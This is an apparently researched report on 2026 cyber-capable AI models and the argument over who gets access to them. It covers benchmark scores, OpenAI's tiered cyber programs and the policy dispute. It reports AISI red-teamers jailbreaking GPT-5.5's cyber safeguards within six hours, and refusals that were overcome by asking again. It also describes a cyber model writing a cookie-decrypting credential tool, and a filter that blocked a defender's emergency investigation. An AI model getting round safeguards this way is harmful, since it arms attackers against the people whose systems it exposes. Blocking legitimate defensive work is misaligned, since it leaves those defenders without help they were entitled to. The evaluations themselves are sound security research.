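GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 2.8 points on the expert tasks, which is well within the margin of error. OpenAI published margins for a pre-release round of AISI tests, in which GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% (±15.9 points) and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% (±19.2 points). If the margin was similar in the later round, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be between about 55% and 87%.

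The margins of error are wide because there are few expert-level tasks. AISI's percentages are all consistent with a set of 21 tasks and five attempts at each, or 105 attempts per model. If so, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, and a single task could account for the difference.

In AISI's earlier results, Mythos Preview scored 73% and GPT-5.5 scored 66.7%. In the later round, each score moved by less than five points, and GPT-5.5 came out ahead. AISI's results are therefore good evidence that the two models were close on this kind of task, but they don't establish which was better.

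GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is easier to believe. The 19-point gap is only about as large as GPT-5.4's margin of error, but GPT-5.5 also did better on the simulated attack and on most of OpenAI's own tests.

These scores measure the model's skill rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it, because OpenAI gave AISI a version that refused fewer cyber requests for the pre-release tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relays AISI's caution that its results may not reflect what the public can use. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was "generally available", which was true of the model but not of everything AISI had tested.

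The distinction matters less if attackers can get around the safeguards. In six hours, AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then made fixes, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether they worked.

### The simulated company attack

The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish, takes place on about 20 machines in four connected networks. The model starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database.

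GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. A difference of one success in ten attempts is very weak evidence that either model is better. The average number of steps completed is more useful because it also counts progress in failed attempts, and both models averaged about 22.

In May, AISI reported 3 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Even this gap could be luck. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 10 attempts each, the split would be at least this uneven more than a third of the time. But the newer Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. GPT-5.5 had failed there in April, getting stuck on the office computers as the first version of Mythos Preview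 had. Together, these results suggest that Anthropic had moved ahead again by mid-May. Anthropic had also given the newer version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

As before, neither network had defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so AISI's caution about well-defended systems applies to GPT-5.5 too.

AISI was also running out of tasks hard enough to distinguish the best models. It estimated that six of its standalone hacking tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the same limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

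### Where Mythos Preview was still ahead

Mythos Preview had a clearer lead on harder tests of exploit development. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 real, known vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers the flaw. The models had two hours per vulnerability to turn the input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. The companies turned off their safeguards for the main experiments.

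| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | Chrome's JavaScript engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |

Mythos Preview built about 30% more exploits than GPT-5.5 overall, but GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The time limit may have held Mythos Preview back, since it used an average of 102 of the 120 minutes, while GPT-5.5 used 70. The tested software had some standard defenses turned off. Turning them on reduced success rates substantially, though not to zero.

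The table also shows that OpenAI's models had improved a lot since March. GPT-5.5 built more than twice as many exploits as GPT-5.4, so a defender who had just been approved for GPT-5.4-Cyber was getting a version of a clearly weaker model.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, one of the hardest common targets, with every defense left on. Mythos Preview gained full control, meaning it could run code of its choice, on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on none in the main test and on one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool, but it was still the only public model of the eight tested to get that far. This fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 could locate flaws in browsers but had trouble turning them into working attacks.

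*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. It concludes that Mythos Preview was substantially better than any public model of the time. That conclusion is fair for exploit development but doesn't fit AISI's April results.

The gap was smaller for finding flaws. In tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for every one it missed and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5, or roughly 92% and 88% of the flaws. The Decoder reported that XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. A company with a fixed budget might therefore find more flaws with the public model, if OpenAI's safeguards allowed the work.

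GPT-5.5 roughly matched the first version of Mythos Preview at standalone hacking puzzles and at moving through an undefended network. It was somewhat worse at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them in a well-protected browser engine. Exploit development was Anthropic's greatest worry when it withheld Mythos Preview.

### The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview

On April 30, the day of AISI's report, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders" within days. He called it "a frontier cybersecurity model" in a post quoted by Dataconomy (2026). The limited preview began on May 7 for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

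OpenAI said that day that it had trained the preview mainly to refuse fewer requests, and that it did not expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

The table compares the responses at the three access levels to OpenAI's two sample requests about the React flaw, one for a demonstration exploit and one for an attack on a live web address.

| Access level | Build a demonstration exploit | Run it against a named system | Intended use |
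|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary account | Declines, and may offer safer help | No example given | General work and coding |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Builds it, with a vulnerable server to test it on | Declines, and offers to help check the user's own systems | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | Prepares the attack and tries it on a test server | Authorized red teaming, penetration testing and checking whether a flaw is exploitable |

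The biggest change for most defenders is between the first two levels. To test whether a patch works, a hospital's security worker needs an exploit and a safe place to run it, and GPT-5.5 with TAC supplied both. The third level matters more to penetration testers, whose job is to attack live systems.

In the last example, the web address was a placeholder, and the only machine GPT-5.5-Cyber reported breaking into was the vulnerable test server. The example shows that the model was willing to prepare an attack on a named system, but not that it could have broken into a real company's website.

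The user gave no sign of having permission to attack the address, so OpenAI relied on stricter identity checks, account controls, monitoring and limits on approved uses. A mistake in those checks would matter more at this level than at the other two, because the model was less likely to refuse.

OpenAI said early testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to automate red teaming of critical systems and to confirm serious vulnerabilities, and it promised technical details later. The announcement also quoted executives at Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk, who praised OpenAI's models and its access program but did not mention GPT-5.5-Cyber.

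## Spring 2026: the argument over who should get cyber-capable models

By early May 2026, companies were offering AI models with strong hacking skills in three ways. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations. OpenAI offered its permissive models to defenders it had vetted, and hoped to admit thousands. It also sold GPT-5.5 to anyone who paid, with safeguards that blocked many of the model's hacking skills. That spring, security researchers, policy scholars and the companies argued over which approach was best. Most of them expected attackers to get similar models eventually, so they mainly disagreed about how long that would take and how much defenders could fix before then.

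### Letting the makers of common software go first

The case for limiting access to a small group starts from the fact that a few organizations maintain the software nearly everyone uses, so one repair protects many people. Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and has fixed them.

Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook and Yahoo and now works at the security company Corridor, called Project Glasswing "really necessary". He estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had about six months before open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, caught up with the best models at finding bugs. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to be able to find and exploit bugs cheaply, without leaving traces for the police. A gang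 that runs a model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, also supported the restriction, although it meant he couldn't use the model. He thought extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". He checked one of Anthropic's examples and found that OpenBSD had released a patch on March 25, in code that was indeed 27 years old. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer who had noticed AI-written bug reports change within about a month from obvious nonsense to reports of real flaws. Those reports reached Kroah-Hartman before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so most presumably came from models anyone could buy. They are evidence that the danger was real, but also that withholding one model would not contain it.

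The value of a head start depends partly on how many flaws are left to find. Stamos described two possibilities. If the models are only one step beyond human ability, there is a "huge but finite pool" of flaws, and every repair is permanent progress. If each new model finds kinds of flaws nobody had imagined, defenders will need a new head start with every release.

The experience of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, gives some support to the first possibility. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities. In May, Mythos Preview examined 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent hours on the reports and confirmed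 only one vulnerability, which was of low severity. Three of the other reports were false alarms and one described an ordinary bug.

Stenberg had not seen any AI tool report a new kind of flaw in curl. He found that new flaws were getting harder to find, though reports still arrived while he was writing. But few programs have been tested as much as curl, so most software probably has many more flaws left.

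His account also describes how restricted access failed to reach curl, the kind of software a head start is supposed to protect. Anthropic offered the model to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted, signed a contract and waited for weeks, but never got access. Someone who already had the model eventually ran the scan for him.

### The defenders outside the group

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie (2026) agreed that the largest software makers should patch first, but objected that 50 companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. Language models work best on software like the examples they learned from, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, so Mythos Preview, working alone, was likely to be weaker on the software in medical devices, factories and regional banks.

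An attacker who knew one of those fields could make up for the weakness. Suppose a former engineer at an insulin pump company wants to attack the pumps. The engineer knows how a pump checks its commands and can tell the model where to look, while the hospital's defenders have neither the model nor that knowledge. Schneier and Lie wanted access for academics and specialists in such fields, so that someone with the same expertise could look for the flaws first.

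They gave no test results to show that the model was weaker on specialized software. It could even be stronger there, since software that few people have examined may contain easier flaws than Firefox does. Either way, a program limited to the best-known vendors would miss some of the flaws in specialized software.

OpenAI objected in its action plan that attackers would not wait while a few approved partners made repairs. Events that spring partly support this objection, since a head start does little good if it ends before the repairs are done. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in late May.

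The strategy would look even worse if attackers did most of their damage through software that no partner maintained. It would look better if criminals with newer models kept failing to break into Firefox or Linux, although other security improvements could also explain their failure.

### Checking identities and admitting many

Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes him as saying that every team needed the means to secure its own systems. Some weaknesses exist only on one organization's network, such as a badly configured login page at a water utility, and Microsoft and Apple can't fix these however good their own access to the models is.

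OpenAI also argued that waiting for an especially dangerous model would mean starting too late, because people were already getting better results from existing models by running them for longer and building better software around them. It thought its safeguards were good enough for a wide release of its general models, and wanted tighter limits only for models it had trained to be permissive. Under the action plan, OpenAI would assign users to access tiers according to how much it trusted them, what their work required and how much they could do for defense. A hobbyist checking personal code would get less access than a company that protects millions of customers.

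One objection to wider access is that every new user adds an account that someone could steal or abuse. In *The Mythos Paradox*, Van Roo made this point about Anthropic's much smaller group. He described each of the 50-plus organizations as an "attack surface" and thought foreign spies would find an average partner much easier to break into than Anthropic. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April, which supports his concern.

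With thousands of users, the risk adds up quickly. As an invented example, suppose a thief has a 0.1% chance of taking over any one account in a given year, independently of the others.

- With 50 accounts, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%.
- With 3,000 accounts, it is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

The difference between the two programs is probably smaller than it appears, because a large Glasswing partner may have hundreds of employees using the model. Someone who takes over a Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) account can use the model until OpenAI notices, but doesn't get a copy of it, so a program with many members can tolerate some stolen accounts if it detects them quickly.

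Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) said the catch in OpenAI's plan was that its checks had to keep attackers out. Even perfect identity checks would not prove that a user had permission to attack a particular system, and OpenAI wanted to get better at confirming that permission before it widened access.

Wide access also helps only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. On April 13, Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that defenders currently had the advantage, because finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier for an AI than finding it and building an attack. But by May 8, in his essay on the danger of Mythos, he thought finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them.

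The two statements may be about different parts of the job. A model can often suggest a fix more easily than it can build a working exploit. But an attacker is finished once the exploit works, while a defender still has to get the fix onto every machine, and some machines can't be patched. So defenders may benefit more from the model's skill but still be at a disadvantage in the rest of the process. Schneier expected more danger in the short term but thought defenders would eventually have the advantage, as AI systems learned to write more secure software.

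The best evidence about OpenAI's approach would be how members used the models. The identity checks would look inadequate if investigators traced serious break-ins to verified members. Wide access would look worth the risk if it let small organizations fix flaws that no vendor would have found for them. OpenAI's published figures on approved organizations and fixed flaws weren't enough to judge either the checks or the value of wide access.

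### Releasing models to everyone, with safeguards

Even a list of thousands of approved defenders may seem too restrictive if attackers will soon have comparable tools. On April 30, three weeks after supporting Anthropic's restriction, Willison noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview but that anyone could buy it. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that the problem was "the general trend of increasing AI capabilities", not any one model.

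Anthropic also moved toward general release on June 9 with Fable 5, a safety-filtered version of its newer Mythos 5 model. It kept the unfiltered model for selected customers and sold the filtered one to everyone else, which was close to what OpenAI had been doing since April.

Some wanted to go further and rely on open models. Hugging Face argued for this on April 21. It hosts many of the world's open models, so it has a commercial interest in their use.

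Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's results to a system that combines the model, a lot of computing power, and software built for finding and patching flaws. Others can build such systems, perhaps around smaller models. Hugging Face argues that open tools give defenders the same kind of abilities attackers can get, and let an organization keep sensitive data on its own machines. It recommends agents that need a person's approval for certain steps.

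In July, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, the restrictions on Anthropic's model blocked the work. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* reports that the team switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai. GLM 5.2 analyzed the logs, and the stolen passwords in them never left Hugging Face's computers. This is a single case, but it shows that a filter meant to stop attackers can also stop a defender in an emergency.

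### How far behind the open models were

In July, AISI published its first public measurement of whether these skills are spreading anyway, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave two open models five attempts at each of 70 separate hacking tasks, and also ran the models on "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company. It then looked for the closed models with the most similar results and compared release dates.

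| Open model | Test | Closest closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Overall, AISI estimated that open models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

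If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched had come out by February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The study's results aren't enough to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

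The study has other limits. Only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so it provides less evidence about the hardest skills. AISI considered the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Both sides can cite these results. A lag of 4 to 7 months means no company can keep such skills from attackers for long. But the lag is longer than the usual 90 days for fixing a reported flaw, so a restriction could give a well-staffed software maker time to finish repairs. It is probably too short for a hospital that must replace old equipment. The spread of open models is therefore a good reason to hurry, but it does not by itself justify releasing a stronger model immediately.

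General release also depends on safeguards that work. AISI's experts took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. If criminals can do the same, a public release immediately ends the defenders' head start. Evidence that safeguards had held up for months against skilled attackers would strengthen the case for general release. There would also be less reason to withhold Mythos Preview if an open model matched it.

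### Who should make the decision

No law governed how Anthropic chose its partners. Schneier and Lie thought the company was trying to act responsibly, but objected that it alone was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked a flaw in a hospital's software, patients would suffer for a choice they had no part in. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. These measures would let outsiders check such decisions even if companies still made them.

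The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that a private company now held powerful exploits for "almost every software project you've heard of". An essay in Just Security expressed relief at Anthropic's restraint but alarm that the government had to depend on it. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus warned that competitors might show less restraint if no government required it.

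Van Roo considered the choice the most responsible option available, given Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon and the lack of an official channel for handing over such a model. But he was troubled that a company had set the order of access and had not put the federal government in the first group. The Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the process as "public-spirited".

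OpenAI responded by replacing hand-picked partners with objective criteria. This is an improvement if the criteria are public and applicants can challenge a refusal. But OpenAI still decided who could get the strongest tools. It wrote the criteria itself, did not publish the full requirements for its top tier, and gave rejected individuals no appeal.

Government control had problems too. In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, bringing the total to around 120. The White House was concerned about misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The second reason would put the government's convenience ahead of other defenders' access. Anthropic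 replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

In *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, Uren (2026) advised the government to watch and learn for a while before adopting strict rules. Within weeks, on June 12, the government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Security companies lost access too, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30.

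OpenAI released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22 with little political resistance, although the model rivaled Mythos. In *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), Axios asked what had really caused the action against Anthropic. But soon afterwards, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved organizations. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, it did so at the government's request and said such control should not become the norm.

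*The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank AEI, called the result an "ad hoc licensing regime". The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that such controls could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money and attention from repairing weak systems.

The case against private gatekeeping depends on a public body making better, or at least more accountable, decisions about who gets access. The June shutdown is evidence that its decisions would not be better, since it cut off defenders along with everyone else. An agency with published criteria, technical staff and a right of appeal might do much better, but the government had not set one up that spring.

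### Were the warnings marketing?

Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "clearly incredible marketing". In an interview with the podcaster Ashlee Vance, he compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb, then selling people a shelter for $100 million. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he also accused some in the industry of using safety to keep AI in the hands of a small group.

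Altman, who ran Anthropic's main competitor, got the price backwards in his comparison. Anthropic was offering its partners and other participants up to $100 million in free credits. Free credits can still be good business, because customers who come to depend on a model may pay to keep using it. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Schneier had no such interest, and he called Glasswing "very much a PR play" that had worked. He suspected that OpenAI announced its own restricted model to win back some attention. In May he added that Anthropic was making "a virtue out of necessity", because Mythos Preview was expensive to run and the company seemed unable to supply it to everyone. Anthropic's statement about computing power contradicts this, and its release of Fable 5 in June suggests it could serve the public by then, but neither establishes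 whether it could have done so in April.

There was also a precedent in 2019, when OpenAI at first declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year. Much more powerful models followed without a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's research director at the time of the GPT-2 decision, according to the magazine article *Mythical monster* (2026).

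Schneier and Willison both thought the publicity about Mythos Preview helped Anthropic and that the danger was real. Stenberg concluded from the curl scan that the excitement was "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that the model was much better than earlier tools. He added that it might do better on other software, and that all modern AI models were good at finding flaws. AISI's tests had shown a large improvement in carrying out attacks, which the curl scan didn't measure.

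Critics soon accused OpenAI of gatekeeping as well. Altman announced the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber about a week after his remarks about Anthropic became public. TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* (2026) sums up the criticism in its headline.

The comparison is only partly fair. Anthropic withheld its strongest model from the public, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted a version that refused fewer requests. Schneier and Lie had made this difference less clear in April when they wrote that OpenAI considered GPT-5.4-Cyber too dangerous for general release. OpenAI's stated reason for restricting it was that the model was more permissive. But OpenAI excluded penetration testers from the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview if they needed that permissiveness but did not protect critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic had excluded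 everyone it hadn't chosen.

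## May to December 2026: stronger cyber models and the Daybreak program

Between May and November 2026, OpenAI released three stronger successors to GPT-5.4-Cyber, brought its access program under the name Daybreak, and gave its newest models a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It kept the basic arrangement from April, in which anyone could buy the general models with safeguards on and vetted defenders got fewer refusals.

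### Four cyber models and a preview

*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) lists four cyber models for 2026, from April, June, August and November. OpenAI's announcements give five dates because they include the limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, which Shao leaves out, as well as its full release on June 22.

| Date | Model | What changed | Who could use it at first |
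|---|---|---|---|
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fewer refusals, help with binary reverse engineering | Highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | Fewer refusals than GPT-5.5 | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June 22 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | More skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Verified defenders with advanced needs |
| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Far fewer refusals, more skill at some exploit work | Approved Daybreak Red customers |
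| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | First cyber model rated Critical | Selected Daybreak Red customers |

The full GPT-5.5-Cyber was more skilled than GPT-5.5, the general model it came from. In June, OpenAI reported that the cyber model turned 39.5% of the known flaws in the ExploitGym benchmark into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests long searches for flaws in complex software, it scored 69.8%, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5.5.

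Scores from different months are hard to compare. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) gives ExploitGym scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The 32.1% score would make GPT-5.6-Cyber worse than the model it replaced. But in August OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was better, and that the company had run both models on a new, more tightly isolated version of the test. The June scores apparently come from the old version.

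### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Daybreak began in May as a name for everything OpenAI offered defenders: its models, the TAC checks, the code-scanning tool Codex Security, and services from partner companies. In August, OpenAI divided access into two levels.

Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer checks that block messages. It is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analyzing malware, investigating break-ins and testing patches. Daybreak Red adds the specially trained cyber models, for people who look for new flaws, prove that attackers could exploit them, or carry out simulated attacks with the owner's permission. A hospital's security team would normally need Blue, while a company the hospital hires to try to break into its systems would need Red.

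One of OpenAI's sample requests shows how much Red allows. It asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. A thief can use such cookies to enter someone's accounts without a password, but a red team might want the program to find out what an intruder could do with an employee's laptop. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without the outer checks, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the program.

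OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests like this one, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes Sol as having "succeeded" in 1.5%, as though the test measured hacking skill. The gap is mostly a difference in the models' willingness to respond.

The August changes also covered what a model does after it accepts a request. Many customers ran these models as agents that execute commands on their own. OpenAI strongly encouraged but did not require Daybreak customers using Codex to turn off full-access mode and use auto-review, which examines any action that needs extra permissions before the agent carries it out. It also advised them to keep agents away from the open internet and from systems in daily use.

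OpenAI also expanded access through security companies. In June it had let an initial group build GPT-5.5, with TAC access, into their products and services. From August, partners could apply to do the same with Blue or Red. Under OpenAI's rules, customers receive the results, but only the partner has access to the model. A water utility can therefore hire a partner to test its network without passing OpenAI's checks itself, and OpenAI has fewer accounts to monitor.

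### A billion dollars in credit

On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders with small budgets, a hundred times what it had promised in February. It gave priority to water systems, electric grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* reports that the money is credit against OpenAI's own products, so the commitment probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion. It may also help sales, because a utility that comes to depend on Daybreak during the six months of credits may then have to pay for it. Shao describes cybersecurity as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to businesses, and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion.

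The credits can still help a lot, because a town with no security budget would otherwise get nothing. But they don't pay for security staff, whom many of these organizations struggle to hire, as Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, so OpenAI included some training and technical help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that submitting the form guarantees neither money nor access to a model.

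### What GPT-6 Cyber could do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra further trained for authorized vulnerability research. OpenAI had released Astra, a general-purpose model, in September.

Before the release, OpenAI's researchers used the model on Firefox and the Linux kernel, two of the most thoroughly examined pieces of software in the world. In Firefox, they found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. The model also helped show that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought, InternetUA reports. In the Linux kernel, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws, and the researchers developed working exploits for 948 of them, including 588 previously unknown flaws.

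The 948 Linux exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. For instance, a student with a login on a university server could read every other student's files. The exploits don't by themselves let an attacker break in from the internet. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits with the same research tools, less than a fifth as many.

GPT-6 Cyber's lead over Astra is harder to judge. On a test that asks for remote attacks on GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, three widely used programs, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra refused them all, even with Blue access, so the test measures only GPT-6 Cyber's skill. On attacks against web applications without the source code, GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% and Astra scored 32%. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the two models broadly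 comparable except on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges.

### Why only some Red customers got it first

OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to some of its approved Red customers and planned to add the rest over the following weeks. Shao attributes the staged release to the risk that attackers could get access to the model and use it. Astra had the same Critical rating, but OpenAI could sell it widely because it refused most dangerous requests. GPT-6 Cyber was as capable but refused fewer of those requests, so someone with a stolen account, or a dishonest customer, could do far more damage with it.

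A small first group is easier to watch, and OpenAI can correct mistakes in its monitoring before thousands of people depend on the model. By default, OpenAI also accepted API requests only from approved networks, which makes a stolen login less useful. Customers who had to wait could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI opened to everyone in Red at the same time. OpenAI created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

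### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In April, OpenAI said that Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. In June, it said that people had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed, and that automated checks had classed over 500,000 as fixed. The June totals include findings of any severity, so they can't be compared directly with the April figure. OpenAI did not explain how these checks determine that a flaw is gone.

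OpenAI's figures for open-source software are more useful because they track flaws through several stages. In Patch the Planet, a project OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, experts check the models' findings before passing them to the maintainers. The table shows the project's totals, which OpenAI published in the autumn, alongside the results from GPT-6 Cyber.

| Effort | Found | Progress toward a fix |
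|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, 65 projects | 1,885 issues | 661 patches written, 458 accepted by maintainers |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 unknown high-severity flaws | Mozilla had released fixes for many by November 5 |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Linux | 948 flaws with working exploits | OpenAI sent developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes |

Patch the Planet had about one accepted patch for every four issues. The share of issues fixed could be higher, since one patch can repair several flaws and some issues may have turned out to be harmless. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches the project wrote, which is a good sign of their quality. But users are protected only once they install the new version, and these figures don't measure how many have done so.

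The delay between finding and fixing flaws in Linux is itself a danger, because hundreds of working exploits for flaws that nobody else knew about would be extremely valuable to a thief until the fixes reach people's machines.

The clearest benefit to defenders came from a general-purpose model. In May, two days before the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Some may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that the fix broke several working attacks. The episode also fits OpenAI's advice that most defenders should start with the general models.

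By June, OpenAI was saying that the bottleneck had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), by its partner Trail of Bits, made the same point, warning of a coming "firehose of bug reports" for already overworked maintainers. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Models can also write patches, but CyberScoop notes research in which nearly state-of-the-art models, working without human guidance, left flaws partly open or added new bugs.

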